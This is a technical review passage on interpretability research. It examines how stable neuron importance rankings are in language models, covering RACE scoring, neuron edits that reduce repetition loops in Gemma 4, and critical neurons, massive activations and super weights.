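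The results on larger models favour RACE somewhat more. In OLMo 3.1 32B, suppressing the top 1% of neurons for mathematics lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.4% to 56.8% with RACE and to 74.0% with the plain mean. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 84.7% to 82.7% with RACE and to 80.8% with the plain mean. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing 50 RACE neurons per layer reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.4% to 8.8%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by three points.

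RACE was much less successful with attention. Suppressing the top 1% of filtered attention units for code in Qwen3-4B lowered MBPP+ only to 65.9% and HumanEval+ only to 80.5%, and AMC fell by even more. The highest-ranked attention units are less specific even before filtering. The top 1% for code, mathematics and Wikipedia text had a joint Jaccard index (the number of units in all three sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.264, compared with 0.085 for MLP neurons. The filter therefore removes many of the units that made the attention ranking effective.

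### A narrower target: Python comprehensions

Wang and colleagues also selected neurons using 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, a compact way of building a list from another list. Suppressing ten of these neurons per layer reduced the number of solutions with a comprehension from 55 to 16 on MBPP+ and from 36 to 14 on HumanEval+. Suppressing the same number of general code neurons reduced them only to 44 and 33. This is good evidence that researchers can target a narrow coding habit through their choice of scoring set.

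They add that the programs mostly still worked, but they checked only those that still contained a comprehension, and 14 of those 16 passed on MBPP+. They didn't check the more important case, which is whether the model found another way to write the others. In all five pairs of outputs they print, the altered program is wrong. One should square every number in a list but returns a list with a single undefined item. The suppression may have damaged the model's ability to write comprehensions without giving it an alternative.

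### The comparison with gradients

For the two gradient-based rankings, Wang and colleagues set negative scores to zero before averaging, while RACE lets positive and negative scores cancel. A neuron whose score alternates between +1 and −1 therefore averages 0.5 with the gradient methods, rather than the 0 it would average with RACE. Applying the same lower bound to signed gradient scores would separate the effect of the score from that of the averaging.

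The gradient methods also explain the answer token of each benchmark problem. Mishra found this to be a poor target when the model reasons first, because the reasoning usually states the answer already. In four models, the loss on the answer after the reasoning was at most 0.0036, which leaves almost nothing to explain. Pruning attention heads by their effect on the answer, instead of on the reasoning, lowered accuracy by 28 and 32 points in the two models with enough data. If the answer tokens in the RACE comparison came after the model's reasoning, the gradient methods were at a disadvantage, particularly in mathematics. One of them, AttnLRP, did beat RACE when Wang and colleagues suppressed five unfiltered attention units per layer for code, with an index of 2.00 against 1.62.

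RACE's advantage in efficiency is clearer. For 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones, scoring added 0.63 times the compute of the forward run, compared with about 144 times for either gradient method. The whole procedure took just under ten minutes for MBPP+ on one consumer graphics card and needed no measurable extra memory. The gap in compute depends on scoring each generated token separately. A single backward pass for the summed log-probability of all 16 tokens would take far less compute than 144 forward runs, but would merge the tokens' scores.

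### How many examples a stable ranking needs

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on growing subsets of MBPP+ and compared the neurons selected from each subset with those selected from all 378 problems. The table gives the average Jaccard index per layer.

| Problems | MLP, top 1% | MLP, top 10% | Attention, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
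| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Even with ten problems, the index is far above the 0.005 expected by chance for the top 1%. But every subset is part of the full set, so the index has to approach 1 as the subset grows, and these figures overstate the agreement between independent samples.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how well rankings from two separate samples would agree. If a neuron's score has variance v across problems, the difference between its mean on a subset of N problems and its mean on the full 378 has variance v(1/N − 1/378). For two separate samples of N problems, the difference in means has variance 2v/N. With N = 100, these variances are 0.0074v and 0.02v. Comparing a 44-problem subset with the full set also gives 0.02v, and judging from the table, the index at that size is probably about 0.7. Two separate samples of 100 problems would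 therefore probably agree at about 0.7, instead of the 0.82 found between a 100-problem subset and the full set. Similarly, the ranking from a fresh set of 378 problems would agree with the original full ranking at about 0.84.

Studies that score neurons in other ways find less agreement between separate samples. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. They scored each neuron by the size of what it writes, weighted by how strongly the model uses its block. For two separate samples of 64 documents from the same domain, the two sets of top 1% neurons shared 51% to 68% of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.34 to 0.52). For samples from different domains, the sets shared 8% to 13%. The samples combined several datasets per domain, so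 they were probably more varied than MBPP+.

*SelectInfer* (2026) compared the most active 40% of neurons across groups of ten prompts. The overlap was 59% to 70% within a task and 24% to 26% between tasks. If these are Jaccard indices, chance alone would give 25%, so the overlap between tasks is no evidence that they share neurons.

Christ and colleagues found that rankings of weights overlapped by roughly 95% between random subsets of 100 or more examples. Part of this agreement is automatic, because their score includes each weight's size, which doesn't change with the examples.

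Which tokens are scored may matter as much as how many. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons only on the first generated token of each answer, suppressing the selected neurons left accuracy at 70.4% on MBPP+ and 76.8% on HumanEval+. They attribute this to the small number of observations, 378 instead of 98,560. But first tokens are also unusual, since they often open a sentence or a block of code. Scoring 378 randomly chosen tokens would show which explanation is right.

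### Agreement with the block is not effect on the answer

RACE measures how much a neuron contributes to the output of its own block, not to the model's answer. Wang and colleagues chose this because later layers can transform or erase what an earlier block writes, so comparing an early neuron directly with the final prediction can mislead. But later layers may also use little of a block's output. Suppose a block writes (10, 1), where the first number is the same for every text and the second decides the answer. A neuron that writes (1, 0) scores 0.995, while one that writes (0, 1), which supplies everything that decides the answer, scores 0.0995. This may be why the unfiltered ranking favours neurons that the model needs for any text.

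The score also doesn't measure the effect of removing a neuron. In the example with three neurons, the one that writes (1, −2) scores 1 out of a total of 3. Removing it changes the block's output from (3, 0) to (2, 2), which is nearly as long but points 45 degrees away, because the neuron's −2 no longer cancels the other two neurons' combined +2.

A positive average is weak evidence that a neuron's output aligns with the others, because each neuron is part of the sum it is compared with. If 10,000 neurons wrote vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the sum would have a length of about 100, and each neuron would score about 0.01 on average from its own contribution to the sum. This could help explain why about 82% of neurons had a positive lower bound after only ten problems. Comparing each neuron with the sum of all the others would remove this effect.

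Neurons that work against their block can matter too. Without a filter, Wang and colleagues suppressed the five neurons per layer with the most reliably negative scores on MATH-500. Accuracy fell to 56.0% on MATH-500 and 35.1% on AMC. Suppressing the five most positive neurons per layer instead gave 63.6% and 29.1%. After filtering, suppressing the negative neurons had almost no effect, so the neurons responsible for the earlier drops were probably of general use.

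The suppression experiments show that the selected neurons affect the answers as a group, but not that they are ranked correctly within it. Mishra ablated MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared their effects on two separate halves of the data. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, whose typical effect was smaller than the rounding error of the model's arithmetic, and 0.78 for groups of 100. These figures describe neurons in general, and a few exceptional ones may have effects large enough to measure. For most of the others, a ranking by RACE can be highly reproducible even when no one can measure whether a neuron matters more to the answer than the one ranked below it.

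## Unstable rankings that still led to useful edits: repetition loops in Gemma 4

A ranking of neurons that is barely reproducible can still be useful if someone tests the candidate neurons it produces. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that make Google's Gemma 4 models repeat themselves. Rankings computed from two loops on the same prompt hardly agreed, but the edits from the search cut loops on held-out prompts by about three quarters.

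### Lists that collapse into repetition

The Gemma 4 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Lazaridis and colleagues edited four of these models. Three of them, E2B, E4B and 31B, have about 2, 4.5 and 31 billion parameters. The fourth, 26B, has 128 alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through a few of them.

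All four Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in repetition loops when writing long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, E2B gets most of the first 47 right and then writes "Volans" 41 times. In other cases, a model repeats the same few tokens until it reaches the length limit. Other open models do this too. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's responses to prompts for structured output and 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

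A common remedy for repetition loops is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. But some texts have to repeat tokens. With a penalty of 1.30, E4B produced corrupted code in at least 20 of 30 attempts at one program, replacing real commands with invented ones. A penalty of 1.15 did not cause this problem.

### From one captured loop to an edit

The search has four steps:

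1. Record one response in which the model loops with thinking on.
2. Set the output of each attention or MLP block to zero in turn, and measure how the probability of the repeated token changes.
3. In a promising layer, score every neuron by gradient × activation, where F is the log-probability of the repeated token, and add up the scores over token positions.
4. Edit the highest-ranked neurons and count the loops in complete responses to eight list prompts. Each prompt runs with eight random seeds, with thinking on and off, for a total of 128 responses.

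The edits set a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, enlarge them, or reverse their sign so that the neuron suppresses the token it used to promote. For the 26B model, Lazaridis and colleagues ranked experts by how much more often the model used them inside the loop than before it. They chose an edit based on the number of loops and the effect on general benchmarks, then tested it on six other prompts with new seeds.

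| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 development responses | Loops in 96 held-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one enlarged | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

For comparison, *Repetition Neurons* (2024) gives an example in which switching off 600 neurons stopped a loop in an earlier model, Gemma 2B.

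### How little the rankings agree

For E4B and 31B, Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the first three steps on six looping responses per model. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally selected. Random choice would usually give the same result, since six random picks from E4B's 42 layers would include a particular layer only 13% of the time. The researchers do not report whether the six responses agreed on a different layer.

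They then compared the neuron rankings within the selected layer.

| Model | Responses compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | Same prompt | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| E4B | Different prompts | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 31B | Same prompt | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| 31B | Different prompts | 0.138 | 0.198 |

The overlap expected by chance depends on the width of the layer. Google's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 10,240 neurons per layer for E4B, and a copy of the 31B file there lists 21,504. If overlap means the share of one list that is also in the other, the overlap expected by chance between two lists of 100 neurons is 100/10,240, or 0.0098, for E4B and 0.0047 for 31B. The observed lists share about 10 neurons in E4B and 20 in 31B, which is about 10 and 44 times the overlap expected by chance. (If overlap means the Jaccard index, the chance values are half as large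 and the ratios double.) The rankings therefore carry some information about which neurons matter, even though most of each list changes. The rank correlation looks worse because weak neurons dominate it.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that different responses get stuck on different words, which changes the quantity F, so the scores don't measure the same thing. Saturation may also contribute. In the E2B loop that Lazaridis and colleagues recorded, the repeated word had a probability p of 0.99997. The gradient of log p with respect to that word's logit is 1 − p, or 0.00003, so every neuron scores close to zero at such a position. The ranking then depends mostly on positions where p was lower.

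### Neurons that ranked highly on two prompts

For the 31B model, Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons on two prompts asking for the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. They tried several ways to combine the rankings and counted loops in the 64 development responses with thinking on. The unedited model looped 13 times.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Loops in 64 responses |
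|---|---|---|
| Near the top for both prompts | 10 to 33 | 9 to 11 |
| Top 200 for either prompt | 367 | 6 |
| Top 1,000 for *The Wire* | 1,000 | 4 |
| Top 1,000 by the sum of both scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Top 1,000 for *Firefly* and top 100 for *The Wire* | 1,062 | 0 |

They conclude that requiring a high rank on both prompts discards neurons that sustain the loop on only one of them. This is not strong evidence against selecting neurons by consensus, because the sets differ greatly in size and loops become rarer as the number of neurons grows. Among sets of equal size, adding the two scores, which favours neurons that matter on both prompts, worked better than using *The Wire* alone, leaving one loop instead of four. In 31B, rankings from different prompts also agreed about as well as rankings from the same prompt, so there is little sign that the prompt causes the differences.

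### Results on held-out prompts

Across the four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 held-out responses. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of development prompts, and all the loops occurred on these. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on them before or after editing. The result therefore shows that the edits carry over to new wordings and seeds, but they were barely tested on new kinds of list. Lazaridis and colleagues estimated a reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 18.0 after allowing for the small number of prompts. For each model separately, the interval included zero.

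Fewer loops did not always mean better answers. E4B is the clearest success, finishing about as many responses as before with equally complete lists. With thinking on, the edited E2B finished only 33 of 48 responses, down from 44, and listed 13 fewer distinct items on average. The edited 31B had trouble with longer responses. On three difficult prompts with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, its loops fell from 26 to 12 in 48 responses, but it finished only 10, down from 16. In most of the remaining responses, it kept correcting itself about facts it could not recall, without repeating itself exactly. General benchmarks showed no statistically detectable loss for any of the four models.

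An alternative to editing neurons is to train the model with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which teaches it to prefer other plausible tokens at the point where a loop begins. *Jais 3* (2026) applied FTPO to all six sizes of a family of Arabic-centric models. Lazaridis and colleagues compared the two approaches on 400 prompts for Qwen3.5-4B. FTPO reduced loops from 181 to 0, and reversing 100 neurons reduced them to 104. The difference in finished responses was smaller. These rose from 95 to 166 after the edit and to 189 after FTPO. On E4B, where the FTPO procedure produced far fewer training examples, the number of held-out loops stayed at 18.

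### Random edits also reduce loops

Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits per model, using the same layers, operations and number of neurons or experts as the selected edit. The table shows loops in 48 held-out responses.

| Model | Thinking | Unedited | Selected edit | Random edits, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B | Off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
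| E4B | On | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B | Off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 31B | On | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B | Off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |

The selected edit did better than all five random edits for E4B in both modes, for E2B with thinking off, and for 31B with thinking on. In 26B, it did no better than switching off random experts. E2B with thinking on and 31B with thinking off had no loops before the edit, so there were none for it to reduce.

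In some cases, random edits account for a considerable part of the improvement. For 31B with thinking on, they removed 4.6 loops on average, nearly half as many as the selected edit did. Any change to the weights can change how a sampled response continues, and some of the new continuations avoid the loop.

### Why a poor ranking can be enough

A ranking that only has to supply candidates can be wrong about most of them. Suppose that 20 of the 10,240 neurons in a layer would each stop most loops if edited. A random choice of 100 neurons includes at least one of them with a probability of 18%. If a ranking gives each useful neuron a 10% chance of reaching the top 100, that probability rises to

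1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

On average, only two of the top 100 candidates would be useful, and those two would often differ from one looping response to the next. Testing each candidate on complete responses would still find the useful ones, and the only harm from a wrong candidate is a wasted test, since it is left out of the final edit.

However, the comparison with random edits does not show how much the ranking contributed, because the selected edits, unlike the random ones, were also chosen by testing many candidates. A fairer control would test an equal number of random candidates on the development prompts and evaluate the best one on the held-out prompts. If that edit did as well as the selected edits, the testing alone would explain their success.

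### What direct testing costs

Testing a single edit requires generating 128 responses of up to 1,536 tokens each, or up to about 197,000 tokens in total, and running the benchmarks. Testing each of E4B's 430,080 neurons separately would take 55 million responses, so some kind of ranking is needed to choose which neurons to test.

Choosing the best of many candidate edits also overstates its effect. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on the development prompts. On the held-out prompts, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4, because it prevented 5 and caused 3. Twelve of the 13 development loops came from the constellations prompt, so the search had mostly fitted the edit to one question.

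A smaller test, such as a weak intervention, may be enough to discard bad candidates. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The model's response to weak steering predicted the results of stronger steering much better than measures of where the model represented the information did.

### The best layer to edit was not the one that ablation found

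In E2B, the captured loop repeated "Scor", the beginning of "Scorpius". Zeroing the MLP block in layer 13 lowered the probability of "Scor" from 0.99997 to 0.017, and zeroing the attention block in layer 14 or the MLP block in layer 15 lowered it to almost zero. Zeroing blocks in layers 10 and 12 had almost no effect. But when Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20, only those in layer 10 reliably reduced loops without harming benchmark scores. Removing neurons in layer 15 could make the problem worse, because the model settled on a different constellation.

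Lazaridis and colleagues tested ablation on a loop that had already formed, whereas the edit has to stop one from forming. They suggest that the layer-10 neuron has a small effect at each token that adds up over hundreds of tokens, but they did not measure this accumulation. As evidence that the effect is small, they report that zeroing the neuron changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. But that probability was 0.99997, so lowering the word's logit by 1 would change it by only 0.00005. The neuron's effect at a single position could therefore be substantial.

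Earlier research on editing facts had found a similar gap. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the language model GPT-J, then rewrote each fact by editing one MLP layer at a time. The tracing result explained 1.6% of the variation in edit success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the last layer's poor results.

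The size of the gap varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, and 0.33 in another. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied calculations in which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign. In all five models, the last quarter of the layers mostly determined the sign. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream corrected between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. It had almost no effect in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the sign and the chosen sign's lead over the other is several times larger.

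Localization can still reduce the number of parameters that need training. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that, in one model, training only the layers identified as causally important corrected an agent's failures nearly as well as ordinary training, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. However, two proposed rules for predicting where this would work failed on other models.

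### A successful edit does not identify the mechanism

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that changing a behaviour by editing one part of a model does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour there, because edits in many other places may work too. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 selected attention heads, and the same kind of shift at 16 random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and editing any one of five of them was enough to produce the effect.

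The same problem applies to the E2B edit, particularly because reversing a neuron adds an effect that the original model never had. When Lazaridis and colleagues zeroed the three neurons in layer 10 that most strongly promoted the loop, four of the 13 loops remained, each stuck on a constellation name. Other neurons could evidently sustain the repetition, so Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found a unique circuit for loops. A further test would be to strengthen the selected neurons in responses that normally finish and check whether this causes loops more often than strengthening equally active neurons from the same layer.

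## When one prompt is enough: neurons that matter for almost every input

A single prompt is enough to identify some important neurons, even though rankings from two loops on the same prompt hardly agreed in the Gemma 4 experiments. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used one 30-token Wikipedia passage to identify 3 to 45 "critical neurons" in each of 21 language models. Setting these neurons to zero raised perplexity at least tenfold in every model, and the models whose answers the paper shows could no longer write readable text.

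### How the search works

Qin and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the passage 100 times and record how much each neuron's activation moves:

importance = average of |a(x) − a(x + 5ε)| over 100 draws

Each entry of ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score does not involve the model's output, so a causal test follows. The test sets the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold.

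Activation size served only as an alternative way of making the shortlist, for comparison. In three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation or gradient size did far less damage than zeroing the three to seven found with the noise method.

Embedding entries in Llama models are usually far below 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 overwhelms the text. The score in effect compares a neuron's activation on real text with its activation on random input. The fifty noisy copies of a photograph, by contrast, stay close to the original. Comparing with random input may partly explain the method's stability, because that side of the comparison is much the same for every text.

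Most of the critical neurons are in the down projections of the first and last layers. They appear to be entries of the MLP block's output, whereas most of the language model studies above scored hidden units. The claim that three neurons out of 1.1 billion can disable a 72-billion-parameter model also uses an unusual way of counting neurons, since that model has only about 2.4 million hidden units.

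### How much damage the neurons do

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
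| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, though the paper's abstract links that figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, where perplexity rose only about 14-fold and zeroing even 1,000 neurons did not produce a hundredfold rise on the search passage.

Three of the largest models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that cannot write readable text fails any such test. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

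In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the four critical neurons severely damages the model only when all four are zeroed together. Zeroing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have missed them, as it misses a and b at the point (1, 1) in the two-neuron network. A smaller damaging set could still exist outside the top of the ranking.

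### The same neurons, or only the same number

Qin and colleagues state that every text of more than ten tokens leads to the same neurons in a given model. The supporting plot and table show only how many neurons were found, not which ones. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they started from the single word "Elara" and expanded it into a short story about an archivist. Prompts of fewer than ten tokens gave between 10 and 39 neurons, and longer ones gave 7. Because all the prompts have the same theme, the experiment tests the effect of prompt length but not of varied content.

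The trouble with short prompts may come from the stopping rule as much as from the ranking. A phrase like "Eternal Memory" is hard to predict, so its perplexity starts high. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens gives a perplexity of about 128,000. If a prompt's perplexity starts above 12,800, it can rise tenfold only if the model does worse than uniform guessing, so the search has to go further down the list.

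A second test used more varied texts, but on a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The texts were eight passages, each in English and in one of four other languages, on subjects from polar bears to the stock market. The test found three neurons for each of the 16 texts, and Qin and colleagues say they were the same three. The passages were all short factual prose, with no code, equations or dialogue.

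Better evidence is that zeroing the neurons found on one passage disabled the models on 1,000 other passages and on the benchmarks. Qin and colleagues also took the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and zeroed them in two older 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and perplexity rose from about 4 to more than 21 million in both. So even if another text gave a slightly different list, zeroing the neurons on the first list would still disable the model.

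### Massive activations

Researchers had found units of this kind before 2025. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied single entries of the residual stream and called an entry massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 entries after each layer, of which at most four are massive. The massive entries are always in positions 1415 and 2533 of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

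Over 100 long texts, the largest of these entries had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which gives a coefficient of variation of 5.5%. In Llama 2 13B, the coefficient of variation was 1.1%. An entry near the median had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

Setting the four massive entries to zero in one layer of Llama 2 7B reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while fixing them at their means left it at 68.94%. These entries therefore look indispensable under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model needs the large values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

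*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into nearly the same vector every time. The token can then become an attention sink, which attracts a lot of attention whatever the text is about.

### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang et al., 2024) traces massive activations back to individual weights, again with a single prompt. Entry j of an MLP block's output is the sum of Wⱼₖxₖ over the hidden units k, where W is the down projection and xₖ is the activation of unit k. When one activation and its weight are both extremely large, their product dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues therefore look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection have a spike. The position of the input spike gives k, and that of the output spike gives j. They remove Wⱼₖ and repeat the search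 until the spikes have mostly gone. No model they tested had more than six such weights, and most had three or fewer.

Removing Llama 7B's single super weight cut average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%, while removing 7,000 other very large weights cut it only to 69.2%. Restoring the massive activation after removing the super weight brought accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must also affect accuracy in ways that don't depend on that activation.

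The two studies support each other. Yu and colleagues' super weights write to residual stream positions that Sun and colleagues had listed as sites of massive activations, position 2533 in Llama 2 7B and position 4743 in Llama 2 13B. Qin and colleagues note that their critical neurons are in the same kind of place, and all three groups may largely be describing one phenomenon.

### What later studies add

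Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether one prompt had been enough by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 text samples and recording which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared in every sample, the next most frequent appeared in 63.3%, and 58 appeared at least once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, though, and nobody has shown that the other recurring positions matter.

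Subramanian and colleagues removed Yu and colleagues' super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they instead removed the two largest weights in the down projections, and this had no effect. The second result mainly shows that weight size is a poor way to find critical units, though they conclude from it that the phenomenon is not universal. In one of those five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues raised perplexity from 12 to 401 by zeroing 11 neurons.

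In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used four prompts instead of one, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. They count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four prompts, then zeroed them in order until the model failed. This search found 30 "keystone neurons" out of 1.2 million in Llama 3.1 8B. When they repeated it with five separate groups of prompts, the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of neurons was 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the model. Activation size therefore worked for shortlisting neurons here, although it did poorly in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

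Zeroing the keystone neurons reduced scores on four benchmarks to zero, but in Qwen3-8B, perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict text fairly well. Massive activations could be replaced by constants, but fixing keystone neurons at their average values in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also reduced all four scores to zero. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ji and colleagues fixed the neurons throughout the response, whereas Sun and colleagues fixed only the few massive entries. Still, it suggests that some units are needed for every input and also carry information about each one.

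Not every model has such a small common set. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compared two models that process images and text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ablating the same five neurons caused a collapse for all ten categories of object in the pictures. In InstructBLIP, a collapse required ablating at least 1,200 neurons, and the number depended on the category. Architecture also affects stability. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that attention-sink tokens ranked lower by activation size, and had less stable ranks, in models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute.

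### Why a single input works here

The two units in the section on circuits, with means of 1.0 and 0.9, were only 0.15 standard deviations apart, so ranking them from a single input often gave the wrong order. The two largest activations in Llama 2 7B have average sizes of 2,557 and 1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. By the same calculation, they are 1,050/164, or 6.4, standard deviations apart. If they vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a single input would give the wrong order less than once in a billion times. The gap between either of them and an ordinary activation is even larger.

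To be identified from one prompt, a unit also has to score higher than hundreds of thousands of others. Among a million ordinary units whose scores follow the same normal distribution, the highest score on any one input will be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A massive activation is thousands of standard deviations above the mean, but a neuron that is only somewhat more important than average will often score below an ordinary unit that happens to score high on that input.

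All inputs share the effect because its cause is mostly in the weights. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports that this abrupt appearance can be predicted from the direction that the layer's weights amplify most. The details are still in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation relies on an assumption about the non-linear function's behavior that holds for only a few models.

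### These neurons explain little about any one behaviour

A unit that matters for every input cannot explain why the model answers "Dublin" to one question and "Paris" to another. The routing neurons in GPT-2 Small and the components shared between tasks were milder cases of the same problem. Patching and mean ablation do not detect constant units, which is an advantage for someone who wants to understand or edit a particular behaviour.

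An indispensable unit can also be a poor place to intervene. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of the weights they classed as super weights in OLMo-1B, the model's accuracy on ARC Easy fell from 61% to 26%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it from 61% to 64%, though they ran this control only once. Ji and colleagues had more success training only the keystone neurons, perhaps because they changed all the weights of each neuron together.

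### Checking with a handful of unrelated prompts

A quick way to check in advance whether one prompt is enough is to score the neurons on five to ten unrelated prompts, such as a news item, a piece of code, a sum and a paragraph in another language, each at least 20 or 30 tokens long. If the same few neurons rank highest on every prompt by a wide margin, a single prompt would have found them, and they are probably needed for every input. In OLMo-1B, a position outside the stable nine appears on at most 63.3% of samples. If the samples are independent, the chance that it appears on all five prompts is at most about 10%, and on all ten at most about 1%.

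If the lists differ, the next step is to score several examples of the task of interest. Units that recur there but not on the unrelated prompts are candidates for task-specific units, and ranking them properly takes many more examples. If even these lists differ, a score from one input is of little use for predicting which units matter on others. In either case, setting the selected units to zero on new prompts shows whether they matter, and setting them to their mean activations shows whether they contribute more than a constant.

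One prompt can be enough to identify particular neurons, but not all the important neurons in a model. In Llama 3.2 1B, Ji and colleagues found 22 keystone neurons, with an average Jaccard index of 0.95 between the sets identified from different groups of prompts. But in the Llama 3.2 models Li and Subramani studied, most of the top 10% of neurons changed from one example of a task to the next.
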